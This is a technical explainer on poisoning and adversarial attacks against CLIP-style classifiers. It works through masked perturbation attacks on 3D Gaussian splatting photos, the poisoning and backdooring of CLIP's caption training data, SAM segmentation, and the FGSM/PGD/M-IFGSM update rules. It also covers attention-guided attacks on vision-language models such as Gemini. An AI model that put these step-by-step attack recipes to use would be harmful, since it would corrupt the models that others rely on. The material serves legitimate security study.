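# Data poisoning of CLIP-style classifiers by segmenting and perturbing image regions

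## CLIP, poisoning and the two places an attacker can act

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. In region-level poisoning, the attacker changes only a chosen part of each image, such as one object, a small patch or a pasted item. CLIP-style classifiers, which label an image by comparing it with short written descriptions, are open to such attacks.

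An attacker who wants a CLIP-style model to give wrong labels can act in two places. In the reconstruction route, the attacker poisons the photographs used to train a 3D model of an object or scene, and an unchanged CLIP then misclassifies pictures rendered from that 3D model. *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack* (Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen, 2024) demonstrated this route on eight everyday objects. In the training-data route, the attacker poisons the image-caption pairs used to train or fine-tune CLIP itself, as *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) showed. The first route leaves the fault in the 3D model and the second leaves it in CLIP's weights, so the two attacks expose different people and require different repairs.

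### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), after training it on 400 million captioned images. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and both produce vectors of the same length so that a program can compare them directly. Newer models still use this two-encoder design. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks several of them, including MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2, as the visual component of language models that accept images.

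Training proceeds in batches. Take a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, and let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. The dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is then their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The similarities form an $N \times N$ grid with the true pairs on its diagonal. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the following loss:

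$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

The fraction on the left is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The fraction on the right is the probability of the correct image for caption $i$. The scale $s$ is the inverse of the temperature and controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. Training adjusts $s$ along with the model's other parameters, up to a cap of 100. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones. A model that gave every combination of image and caption the same similarity would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, or about 10.4.

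*Generative Models* (2026), an overview, points out that the only supervision is the record of which image and caption arrived together. Nobody checks that the caption fits the image, so a false pair enters the loss in the same way as a true one. If $p$ is the probability of the listed caption, the gradient that draws image and caption together has size $s(1-p)$ in the left-hand term. This size is close to zero for a pair that the model already matches well and close to its maximum for a pair that the model finds implausible. Attacks through the training data exploit this because a false caption usually makes an implausible pair and so produces a large gradient.

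### How CLIP assigns a label

CLIP can classify images into categories that nobody trained it to separate, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The user writes each category into a prompt such as "a photo of a basketball", and the text encoder turns the prompts into vectors $t_1, \dots, t_K$. CLIP's own evaluation used 80 prompt templates, Carlini and Terzis note, among them "a toy basketball". For an image with vector $u$, the probability of category $k$ is

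$$p_k = \frac{e^{s\,u\cdot t_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s\,u\cdot t_j}}$$

This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The predicted label is the one with the highest similarity.

Suppose the labels are "apple", "peach" and "ball", and a photograph of an apple has similarities of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.22 with the three prompts. Multiplying by a scale of 100 gives scores of 28, 24 and 22. Dividing the exponentials of these scores by the largest one gives $1$, $e^{-4} \approx 0.0183$ and $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$, which sum to 1.0208. The probability of "apple" is $1/1.0208$, or about 98%, with 1.8% for "peach" and 0.2% for "ball".

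That 98% comes from a gap of 0.04 in similarity. At this scale, each 0.01 of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a small movement of the image vector can change a confident answer. If the similarity with "apple" falls by 0.03 to 0.25 and the similarity with "peach" rises by 0.03 to 0.27, while "ball" does not change, the model gives "peach" a probability of 88% and "apple" 12%.

If the text vectors for "apple" and "peach" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a value chosen for illustration, their difference has length $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.63$. Turning the image vector by $\arcsin(0.04/0.63)$, about 3.6 degrees, in the most damaging direction makes the two labels tie, and a turn of about 5.4 degrees produces the 88% answer. The attacker only has to find pixel changes that turn the vector a few degrees in the right direction, and the picture does not have to look anything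 like a peach to a person.

The probabilities also depend on the list of labels. A score of 98% means that one description fits the image much better than the others in the list, and the same image could score far lower against a longer list. This makes confidence scores from different experiments hard to compare.

### Why one region can move the whole vector

Zeybey and colleagues attacked CLIP ViT-B/16, whose image encoder is a vision transformer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built this type of network by feeding pieces of an image, in place of words, to a transformer, an architecture for text. The encoder cuts a 224×224 image into squares of 16×16 pixels, which makes $224^2/16^2 = 196$ patches with $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ colour values each. A linear map converts each patch's values into a patch vector, and the encoder adds information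 about the patch's position. It also adds one extra vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence.

The sequence then passes through layers of self-attention, twelve in the base-size model. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the sequence, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. The final state of the class token represents the image, and CLIP maps it into the space shared by images and captions.

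Self-attention is global, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues emphasise, whereas a convolutional network begins by combining neighbouring pixels. The class token can draw on any patch from the first layer onwards. If an attacker alters only the pixels of an object that covers 60 of the 196 patches, both the content of those 60 patch vectors and the attention weights they receive from other vectors can change, and the single vector for the whole image moves. The background patches are unchanged at the input, but after one layer of attention their vectors also include information from the altered patches.

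A small region can matter more than a large expanse of sky if the class token responds to it strongly. A region also does not have to follow the grid of patches. An object's outline usually cuts through some patches, and changing one pixel is enough to change the vector of the patch that contains it. This account of patches does not apply to the CLIP model that Carlini and Terzis attacked, which used a convolutional image encoder, ResNet-50. But that encoder also condenses each image into one vector, so a local change can still shift the label of the whole image.

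### Adversarial examples and poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which makes such examples with little computation. The attacker computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then shifts every value slightly in that direction. One image classifier of the period misclassified 89.4% of images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. M-IFGSM, the method of Zeybey and colleagues, repeats such steps inside the outline of one object.

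CLIP shares the weakness. *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a defence that works while the model is in use, describes CLIP as highly vulnerable, and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) starts from the same premise. In the usual formulation the attacker has an image $x$ with true label $y$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Under the constraint, each colour value can change by at most $\epsilon$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative logarithm of the zero-shot probability of the true label, so raising the loss lowers that probability, which was 98% in the apple example.

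In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)), poisoning attacks take place while a model is learning, and evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples, take place after deployment. In Carlini and Terzis's notation, a poisoning attacker adds a set of poisoned examples $\mathcal{P}$ to a clean training set $\mathcal{X}$, and the victim runs the training procedure $\mathcal{T}$ on the union and obtains a poisoned model, $f' = \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{X} \cup \mathcal{P})$. The attacker can also modify examples that are already in the training set, which NIST also counts as poisoning.

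Replacing an adversarial example with the original photograph restores the correct label, because the attack never changed the model. Data poisoning causes a fault in whatever is trained on the data, and that fault remains even after the poisoned files are gone.

Both kinds of attack can be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label and accepts any wrong label. With the apple photograph, an untargeted attack succeeds if either "peach" or "ball" passes "apple", and "peach" is only 0.04 behind. An attack targeting "ball" has to close a gap of 0.06 and overtake "peach" as well. Zeybey and colleagues give formulas for both versions, but their tables report only how often the true label still came first or among the top five. This measures the success of an untargeted attack, not how reliably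 an attacker could choose the wrong label.

Both NIST and Carlini and Terzis use "targeted poisoning" to mean an attack on particular inputs the attacker has chosen, such as one photograph, rather than an attack that degrades the model in general. An attack on a single photograph could be targeted in this sense even if the attacker would accept any wrong label.

### The reconstruction route

The 3D models in this route come from 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), a method that turns ordinary photographs of a scene into a model that can be rendered from new angles. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. Software first works out where each camera stood and produces a sparse cloud of points. Each point becomes a Gaussian, a soft, semi-transparent blob with a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the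 viewing direction. The program renders the blobs from the position of each photograph, measures the difference from the photograph, and adjusts, adds and removes blobs to reduce it. The paper's finished scenes contained one to five million blobs and rendered in real time.

Zeybey and colleagues attacked before this process began. A segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, outlined the object in each photograph. M-IFGSM then perturbed the pixels inside the outline, using CLIP's gradients to find changes that would mislead it. The researchers trained a 3DGS model on the altered photographs, 35 for each object, then rendered the model and used CLIP to label the renders.

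CLIP appears twice in this sequence, as the source of the gradients and as the classifier at the end, but no step changes its weights. The researchers never retrained it. In symbols, let $V'_k$ be the altered photograph from camera position $\Pi_k$, $\mathcal{G}$ the set of Gaussians, $R$ the renderer, $\ell$ the difference between two pictures and $f$ CLIP's image encoder. The attack has the form

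$$\mathcal{G}' = \arg\min_{\mathcal{G}} \sum_k \ell\big(R(\mathcal{G};\Pi_k),\, V'_k\big), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; f\big(R(\mathcal{G}';\Pi)\big)\cdot t_c$$

The prime marks the parts the attacker has corrupted, the photographs and the Gaussians fitted to them. The encoder $f$ and the text vectors $t_c$ have no prime because the attacker does not change them. The sum on the left compares pictures with pictures and uses no labels or classifier. *Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning* (Bui-Huynh, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) gives the sum in full. The reconstruction reproduces whatever colours the photographs contain, as far as a single 3D model can match them from many angles at once.

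The experiment assumes that the attacker controls every photograph used to train the scene and has what NIST calls white-box knowledge of the classifier, meaning its architecture and weights. Anyone can download CLIP, so the second condition is easy to meet. Controlling the photographs is harder, but it is plausible when somebody builds a 3D model from a set of pictures that a stranger has published.

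### The training-data route

In the training-data route the attacker publishes images with captions and waits for them to enter the data from which someone trains a CLIP-style model. Carlini and Terzis argue that this is realistic because developers scrape such data from the internet without human review. Training on the poisoned set yields altered encoders, and the classification rule becomes

$$(f', g') = \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{X} \cup \mathcal{P}), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; f'(x)\cdot g'(\text{prompt}_c)$$

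The primes now mark CLIP as the part the attacker has changed. The picture $x$ may be an ordinary, unaltered photograph. Alternatively, the attacker may have planted a backdoor, a learned rule that gives a chosen label whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears. The attacker must then also get the trigger into the picture at the time of use. NIST singles out backdoors as the attacks that require control over both training and test data.

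The attacker's position is almost the reverse of the one in the reconstruction route. Carlini and Terzis assume an attacker who controls a tiny share of the training pairs, a few among millions in the attack that needs the fewest, and has no access to the model's gradients. The attacker does not need to compute pixel perturbations, because a false caption can be enough. Image regions matter when the attacker alters only part of each training image, for example by overlaying a small patch and pairing the result with captions for the desired label.

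### Where the phrase comes from

The description of this attack as data poisoning dates from June 2025, when *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in its survey of earlier work, described the method of Zeybey and colleagues as "data poisoning through segmentation and perturbation of target regions within images". Zeybey and colleagues had presented it as an adversarial attack. According to the survey, the attack was aimed at a single model, CLIP ViT-B/16, sought targeted and untargeted misclassifications, and did not directly manipulate the 3D scene. A later paper from the same group, *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), again describes the work as data poisoning, by means of "segmented image perturbations".

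The remark about direct manipulation refers to another point of entry, the finished scene. DAGGER, one of the attacks Hull and colleagues introduced in June 2025, edits the colours and other properties of the Gaussians in a finished scene file without changing the photographs. ComplicitSplat also starts from an already released scene and fine-tunes it on doctored renders. Zeybey and colleagues instead altered only the photographs, and ordinary 3DGS training carried the changes into the scene.

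"Poisoning" is the right word for the attack on the reconstruction. The photographs are training data, because 3DGS fits millions of parameters to them by gradient descent, and the fault persists in the scene for everyone who later renders it. The same doctored photograph can be an adversarial example for a different reconstruction program. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacks feed-forward 3DGS models, in which a network trained in advance predicts the Gaussians from a few photographs in a single pass. The photographs are only input to that finished network, so the paper calls the doctored ones adversarial examples.

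Researchers on 3DGS use "poisoning" broadly. Bui-Huynh and colleagues extend it to "any unauthorized intervention modifying the learned 3DGS representation", which includes even hidden watermarks added to a finished model. Poison-Splat, another attack in their benchmark, perturbs training photographs to make reconstruction inefficient, not to produce a wrong label. It increases the number of Gaussians, the memory use and the training time by a factor of two to seven.

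Zeybey and colleagues altered the photographs used to build a 3D model, long after CLIP had finished training. Renders of the 3D model are therefore adversarial examples for CLIP, and the term "data poisoning" is misleading here because it suggests that CLIP learned from the bad data. Other users of the same CLIP are at risk only if they classify pictures of the poisoned scene. Screening CLIP's 400 million training pairs would not reveal the attack, because the altered photographs were never among them. The direct remedy is to rebuild the scene from clean photographs. Switching to another classifier might also help, but Zeybey and colleagues tested only the model for which they had computed the noise.

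## How the target region is segmented and chosen

In the reconstruction route, the attacker first chooses which pixels of each photograph to alter. Zeybey and colleagues used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model from Meta, for this step. SAM produces a mask, a grid the size of the image that holds 1 where the attack may change a pixel and 0 everywhere else. If the mask leaves out part of the object, no later step adds noise there.

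### From a prompt to a mask

Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (*Segment Anything*, 2023) trained a segmentation model called SAM on 1.1 billion masks from 11 million photographs. The user supplies a prompt, such as a point on an object or a box around it, and SAM returns an outline. The training masks had no class labels, so SAM can outline a couch without identifying it as a couch.

The image encoder is a large vision transformer. According to the paper's *Supplementary material* (2023), it takes an image rescaled and padded to 1024×1024 pixels and produces a 64×64 grid of vectors. This is the slow step, but it runs only once per image, regardless of how many prompts follow.

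The prompt encoder turns the user's prompt into vectors of the same length. For a point, it adds a code for the position to a learned vector that marks the point as foreground or background. It encodes a box as two vectors, one for the top-left corner and one for the bottom-right.

The mask decoder combines the two through layers of attention that run in both directions, from prompt to image and from image to prompt. It then enlarges the grid to 256×256 and computes a single output vector $w$ for the mask. If $z_{h,w'}$ is the image vector at row $h$ and column $w'$, the mask is

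$$M_{h,w'} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w\cdot z_{h,w'} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A single point can be ambiguous, since a click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. SAM therefore produces three candidate masks for one point, which often correspond to a whole object, a part and a smaller part. It also gives each mask a quality score, which is an estimate of the mask's intersection over union (IoU) with the object. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so it equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The score estimates how well the mask fits some object, so an accurate mask of one cushion can score as highly as an accurate mask of the whole couch.

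Zeybey and colleagues used ViT-H, the largest version of the original 2023 SAM, without further training. They do not name the prompts they gave it, but they list masks, bounding boxes and quality metrics as its outputs. These outputs fit SAM's automatic mode, which prompts the model with a regular grid of 32×32 points, discards masks with low scores and removes near-duplicates. This mode left about 100 masks per image in Meta's own photographs. If the researchers used this mode, a person or a rule still had to pick the target from many masks in each of the 41 photographs of an object.

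### What newer versions add

SAM 2 extended the method to video but still needs points, boxes or masks as prompts (*The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family*, 2025). In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) replaced the click with a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus". The original SAM supported text prompts only as a proof of concept. SAM 3 looks for every object that matches the phrase and returns a separate mask for each. The user can also draw a box around one example to find the others. Meta's *facebook/sam3* page has instructions for combining a phrase with a box around something to exclude.

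SAM 3 also tracks objects across video frames, whereas the original SAM processes each image separately. A tracker stores features of each object from earlier frames in a memory bank and uses them to predict the object's mask in the next frame. A detector searches each new frame independently, and SAM 3 matches the detector's masks to the tracker's by their overlap.

Text prompts can also be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues give the examples of "mouse", which can mean a device or an animal, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. Zeybey and colleagues attacked eight objects, including a mouse.

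### The editable object and the fixed background

With a mask $M$, the attacker can write a photograph $X$ as the sum of two images:

$$X = M\odot X \;+\; (1-M)\odot X$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term contains the object on a black background, and the second contains the background with the object blacked out. Zeybey and colleagues call the second term the inverse image. They compute it once and add it back unchanged at every step of the attack, so the background of the finished picture is identical to the original. CLIP still receives the whole picture at each step, so the best change to a pixel on the couch can depend on the wall behind it, even though the attack cannot alter the wall.

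Where the mask's edge cuts through one of CLIP's 16×16-pixel patches, the attacker controls only part of that patch. If the mask covers 100 of the 256 pixels, the attacker can change 300 of the 768 colour values. Since the encoder's first step is a linear map $E$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the patch vector by exactly

$$E(x + m\odot\delta) - E(x) = E(m\odot\delta)$$

where $x$ holds the patch's colour values and $m$ its piece of the mask. The 468 fixed values add nothing to the change, but they remain in the patch vector and continue to describe the real background.

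A square object 96 pixels wide fills exactly 36 patches if its edges line up with the grid. If the object moves 8 pixels right and 8 pixels down, it touches 49 patches, covering 25 completely, 20 by half and 4 by a quarter. The attacker can still edit the same number of pixels, but now fully controls 25 patches instead of 36 and partly controls another 24. Whether this helps or hurts the attack depends on the picture, and Zeybey and colleagues did not measure the effect.

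### Where masks go wrong

One of the eight scenes in the experiment contained two couches, and the mask covered only one of them. The attack filled that couch with noise, so every photograph still showed an ordinary couch. CLIP still labelled most renders of the finished 3D model correctly. Zeybey and colleagues attribute this to the limits of current masking techniques in scenes with several objects of the same class.

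Carion and colleagues note that a visual prompt in SAM 1 and SAM 2 yields only a single object instance, which explains the failure. An outline of one couch is a complete and correct response to such a prompt, but the attacker wants to suppress the label "couch", which applies to both couches. An attacker who notices the problem can prompt SAM once for each couch and take the union of the masks, or give SAM 3 the word "couch". Because nobody corrected the automatic pipeline, the failure does not show that a scene with two couches resists the attack.

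A mask can also select the wrong thing. Mintun and colleagues tested SAM on photographs of people by placing random points on each person. With one point, the average IoU was about 55%, largely because the model often outlined only a piece of clothing or another part of the person. With three points, it rose to about 90%. In an attack, a mask that covers only a suitcase's handle would leave most of the suitcase clean, and a mask of the neighbouring object would put all the noise on the wrong object.

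Loose edges are a milder problem. When professional annotators corrected a sample of SAM's automatic masks, 94% of the originals had an IoU above 90% with the corrected version. For the 96-pixel square, an IoU of 90% corresponds to a mask that extends about two and a half pixels too far on every side. The decoder's 256×256 grid is slightly finer than CLIP's 224×224 input, so resolution alone accounts for only about one pixel of this. Before Meta cleaned up the automatic masks, about 4% included stray specks and another 4% had small holes.

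A margin of two pixels hardly matters in a single picture, but it matters more in 3D because the background just outside an object's outline changes as the camera moves. Noise that spills over the edge of an apple covers part of the table in one photograph and part of the wall in the next, so no single surface in the 3D model can hold it.

Masks that disagree between views cause a similar conflict on the object itself. Suppose the mask includes a couch's cushion in 20 of the 35 training photographs and omits it in the other 15. The 3D model then has to fit one cushion to 20 altered pictures and 15 clean ones. It can keep some of the noise, because a Gaussian's colour can vary with viewing direction, but fitting the clean pictures brings the cushion closer to its true appearance. Zeybey and colleagues don't report how accurate their masks were or how well the masks agreed across views, so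 their results can't distinguish this effect from other causes of the noise fading.

A tracker such as the one in SAM 3 should reduce the disagreement. The source recordings had about 200 frames per object, and the researchers kept every fifth one. An attacker could track the object through all the frames and then discard those not needed for the reconstruction.

Agreement between views matters only in the reconstruction route, because the training-data route doesn't require two images to show the same object. An attacker who poisons training data can still use a mask to decide which pixels to change, but the mask's outline doesn't have to match from one image to the next.

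### Choosing a region by its effect on the model

An object mask marks where the object is, which may not be where a change would affect the model most. Three attacks on vision-language models use other methods to choose which pixels to change. All three alter images at inference time, so they are not poisoning, but their experiments help show how much location matters.

SAGA (Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack) chooses where to perturb an image using an attention map, which records how strongly a model weights each patch. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, describe the image and took the map from one of its layers. The attack runs in ten stages. The first uses the tenth of the image with the most attention, the second uses the top fifth, and so on up to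 the whole image. Each stage picks three regions, or hotspots, and the attack spends 10 of its 300 steps on each of the 30 hotspots. Each step uses gradients from three CLIP models to push the image towards a false description.

The attention weights over all patches add up to 1, so if one region loses weight, others must gain it. Suppose the attack reduces a hotspot's share of attention from 30% to 15%. The remaining patches' combined share rises from 70% to 85%, and if their relative proportions stay the same, each one's share grows by a factor of $0.85/0.70 \approx 1.21$. The patches that already had the most attention gain the most in absolute terms, so SAGA attacks them in the next stage. In the measurements, the next most prominent regions gained about two and a half times as much average attention as the rest of the image.

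SAGA made Gemini 2.5 Flash give a description close to the false one for 49% of images, compared with 36% for the best earlier attack. Kwak and colleagues then kept the schedule and changed only the regions:

| Regions attacked | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| High attention | 49% | 47% |
| Random | 47.2% | 45% |
| Low attention | 46.2% | 43% |

On Gemini, the attack scored only two points lower with random regions than with high-attention ones, so most of its advantage over the earlier attack came from something other than the choice of region. The two-point gap could also be partly due to chance.

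The order of the updates mattered more. With the same hotspots and number of steps, SAGA's order succeeded on average for 49% of images across four models, compared with 43% for cycling through the hotspots one step at a time, 41% for a random order and 40% for the reverse order. The advantage varied widely between models. On Qwen3-VL-235B, SAGA's order reached 63% and the alternatives 46% to 51%, while on Gemini 2.5 Flash the reverse order did just as well as SAGA's.

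The XSPA attack (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes only two thin diagonal lines that form an X, regardless of what the picture shows. The X covers about 1.76% of the pixels in a 224×224 image, and 1.04% (1,532 pixels) in the 384×384 images used for controlled comparisons. To compensate for the small area, the attack can change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full colour range, whereas SAGA allows about a sixteenth. On 300 photographs, the X reduced the zero-shot accuracy of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open reproduction of CLIP, from 97% to 30%.

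Moving the centre of the X or changing its angle made little difference, but wider or denser lines made the attack much stronger. The division into patches may help to explain this. On a 14×14 grid, two corner-to-corner diagonals pass through 28 patches, a seventh of the total, but cover a much smaller share of the pixels.

Yet the choice of pixels still matters when there are so few. Hu and colleagues compared the X with an attack that changed the 1,532 pixels with the largest gradients, keeping all other settings the same. The gradient-based attack produced the intended wrong label for 94.4% of images, and the X did so for 83.4%. An attacker who can change thousands of pixels on a couch has less reason to choose them so carefully.

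HiPS (Hiding in Plain Sight) selects its target by name. Daw, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images*, wanted a captioning program to leave one object out of its description and still mention the other. If $S_j$ is CLIP's similarity between the picture and the name of the object to hide, and $S_i$ the similarity with the name of each other object, the attack maximises

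$$-\lambda_1 S_j + \lambda_2 \sum_{i\neq j} S_i$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between hiding the target and keeping the rest. No mask limits the noise, so it may cover the whole picture. On 50 hand-picked photographs with two main objects each, the attack succeeded for 94%, or 90% when it used full captions instead of object names. Without the second term, the captions still omitted the target in 90% of cases but mentioned the other object in only 78%, and the share meeting both conditions fell to 72%.

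With this objective, nobody would have to outline the couches in the couch scene. The similarity with "couch" depends on everything in the picture that resembles one, so the gradient can reach both couches. However, the noise may also spread to the walls and floor. Zeybey and colleagues used a mask to avoid this because they expected background noise to damage the 3D reconstruction.

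## How the masked perturbation is computed

Once the attacker has a mask, they must compute how to change each pixel inside it. Zeybey and colleagues did this by repeating the fast gradient sign step inside the mask. The single-step rule dates from 2014, and the repeated version from 2016.

### A single gradient-sign step

Let $X$ be the image, $y$ its true label and $J(X,y)$ the loss, again the negative logarithm of the label's probability. The gradient $g = \nabla_X J$ has one entry per colour value, and $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as value $i$ rises. For a small change $\eta$,

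$$J(X+\eta,\,y) \approx J(X,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

If no value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the most that value $i$ can add to the sum is $\epsilon|g_i|$, and the attacker gets that amount by moving it $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. Doing this for every value gives the fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$X^{\text{adv}} = X + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X,y)\big)$$

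The estimated rise in the loss is $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of colour values and $m$ is the average size of the gradient entries. A 224×224 image has 150,528 colour values. If $m$ were 0.00002 per brightness level, a figure chosen for illustration, changing every value by one level out of 255 would raise the loss by about 3. The apple photograph starts with a 98% probability for "apple" and a loss of 0.02, so the probability would fall to about 5%.

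Random noise of the same size has very little effect, because the helpful and harmful changes mostly cancel. If every gradient entry had the size above, the typical net effect of random one-level changes would be $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.008.

The gradient also determines which wrong labels an untargeted attack favours. Write $z_k$ for the score of label $k$, meaning its similarity with the image multiplied by CLIP's scale, and $p_k$ for its probability. Differentiating the loss gives

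$$\nabla_X J(X,y) = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\nabla_X z_k \;-\; (1-p_y)\,\nabla_X z_y$$

A step therefore lowers the true label's score and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. For the apple, "peach" has about seven times the weight of "ball", so the attack tends to move towards "peach" even though nobody chose that label. At 98% confidence, the weights on the right are tiny because $1-p_y$ is 0.02. The sign function discards this overall size, so the first step moves the pixels as far as any later one.

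### Repeating the step

The estimate above treats the loss as a straight line, which holds only close to the original picture. A direction that is best at the start may be a poor one after a large step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$X_{n+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Big\{X_n + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_n,y)\big)\Big\}$$

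This version has two settings, while the single-step version has one. The step size $\alpha$ is how far a value moves in each step, and $\epsilon$ is the furthest it may end up from its original value. The clipping function moves any value outside that limit to the nearest permitted one, and also keeps values between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon+4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which is 20 steps when $\epsilon = 16$.

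Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using the classifier Inception v3. A single step halved the accuracy even at the smallest $\epsilon$, but larger values did little further damage until about 32. Above that, the noise also began to make the pictures unrecognizable to people. The repeated version caused more errors than the single step at every $\epsilon$ below 48. In later experiments they kept $\epsilon$ at 16 or less, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

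The attacker can target a chosen label by computing the loss for that label and subtracting the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the label to which the classifier assigned the lowest probability, which produces errors such as labelling a dog as an airplane rather than as another breed of dog.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of the repeated attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

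$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ projects the picture to the nearest point in that set. If $\mathcal{S}$ allows each value to change by up to $\epsilon$, the projection is the same as the clipping used by Kurakin and colleagues.

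Mądry and colleagues also started the attack from random points inside the permitted set. On small images of digits and objects, the loss levelled off after a few steps, and 100,000 random starts on the same image ended with very similar losses. Extra steps therefore add little once the loss has levelled off, and the attack's strength depends mostly on $\epsilon$.

### Adding the mask

The untargeted form of M-IFGSM is

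$$X_{n+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{0,255}\Big\{X_{\text{inv}} + M\odot\Big(X_n + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_n,y_{\text{true}})\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

and the targeted form is

$$X_{n+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{0,255}\Big\{X_{\text{inv}} + M\odot\Big(X_n - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_n,y_{\text{target}})\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

$X_n$ is the picture after $n$ steps, and $X_0 = X$ is the original photograph. $M$ is the mask, and the inverse image $X_{\text{inv}} = (1-M)\odot X$ holds the background. $y_{\text{true}}$ is the correct label, and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the label the attacker wants. $\epsilon$ is now the size of each step. $\operatorname{Clip}_{0,255}$ replaces negative values with 0 and values above 255 with 255.

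In an example untargeted attack with $\epsilon = 2$, one colour value inside the object is 120 and one in the background is 200. The gradient at the object's value is positive every time, while the gradient at the background value changes sign.

| Step | Gradient sign, object | Object value | Gradient sign, background | Background value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 120 | | 200 |
| 1 | + | 0 + 1 × (120 + 2) = 122 | − | 200 + 0 × (200 − 2) = 200 |
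| 2 | + | 0 + 1 × (122 + 2) = 124 | + | 200 + 0 × (200 + 2) = 200 |
| 3 | + | 0 + 1 × (124 + 2) = 126 | − | 200 + 0 × (200 − 2) = 200 |

The mask cancels the proposed change to the background, and $X_{\text{inv}}$ restores the original value. In a targeted attack, the gradient comes from a different loss, so its signs may differ from those in the table. If they were the same, the object's value would fall to 118, 116 and 114.

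A masked step raises the estimated loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of $|g_i|$ over only the values inside the mask. An object that fills 60 of CLIP's 196 patches covers 46,080 of the image's 150,528 values, so the attacker has fewer small contributions to add up.

The update computes noise for each photograph separately, without coordinating it across camera angles. A few months earlier, in *One Noise to Rule Them All*, the same group (Ergezer, Duong and colleagues, 2024) had computed a single perturbation for several views of a rendered object and then applied it to held-out views.

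### No limit on the total change

M-IFGSM drops the separate limit on the total perturbation and uses $\epsilon$ only as a step size. Zeybey and colleagues describe $\epsilon$ as controlling the perturbation's magnitude, but their pseudocode more accurately calls it a learning rate. The method clips values only to the valid pixel range, 0 to 255, so after $N$ steps a value can lie up to $N\epsilon$ from the original. In the table, three steps of 2 moved the object's value by 6, whereas clipping to within 2 levels of the original would have held it at 122.

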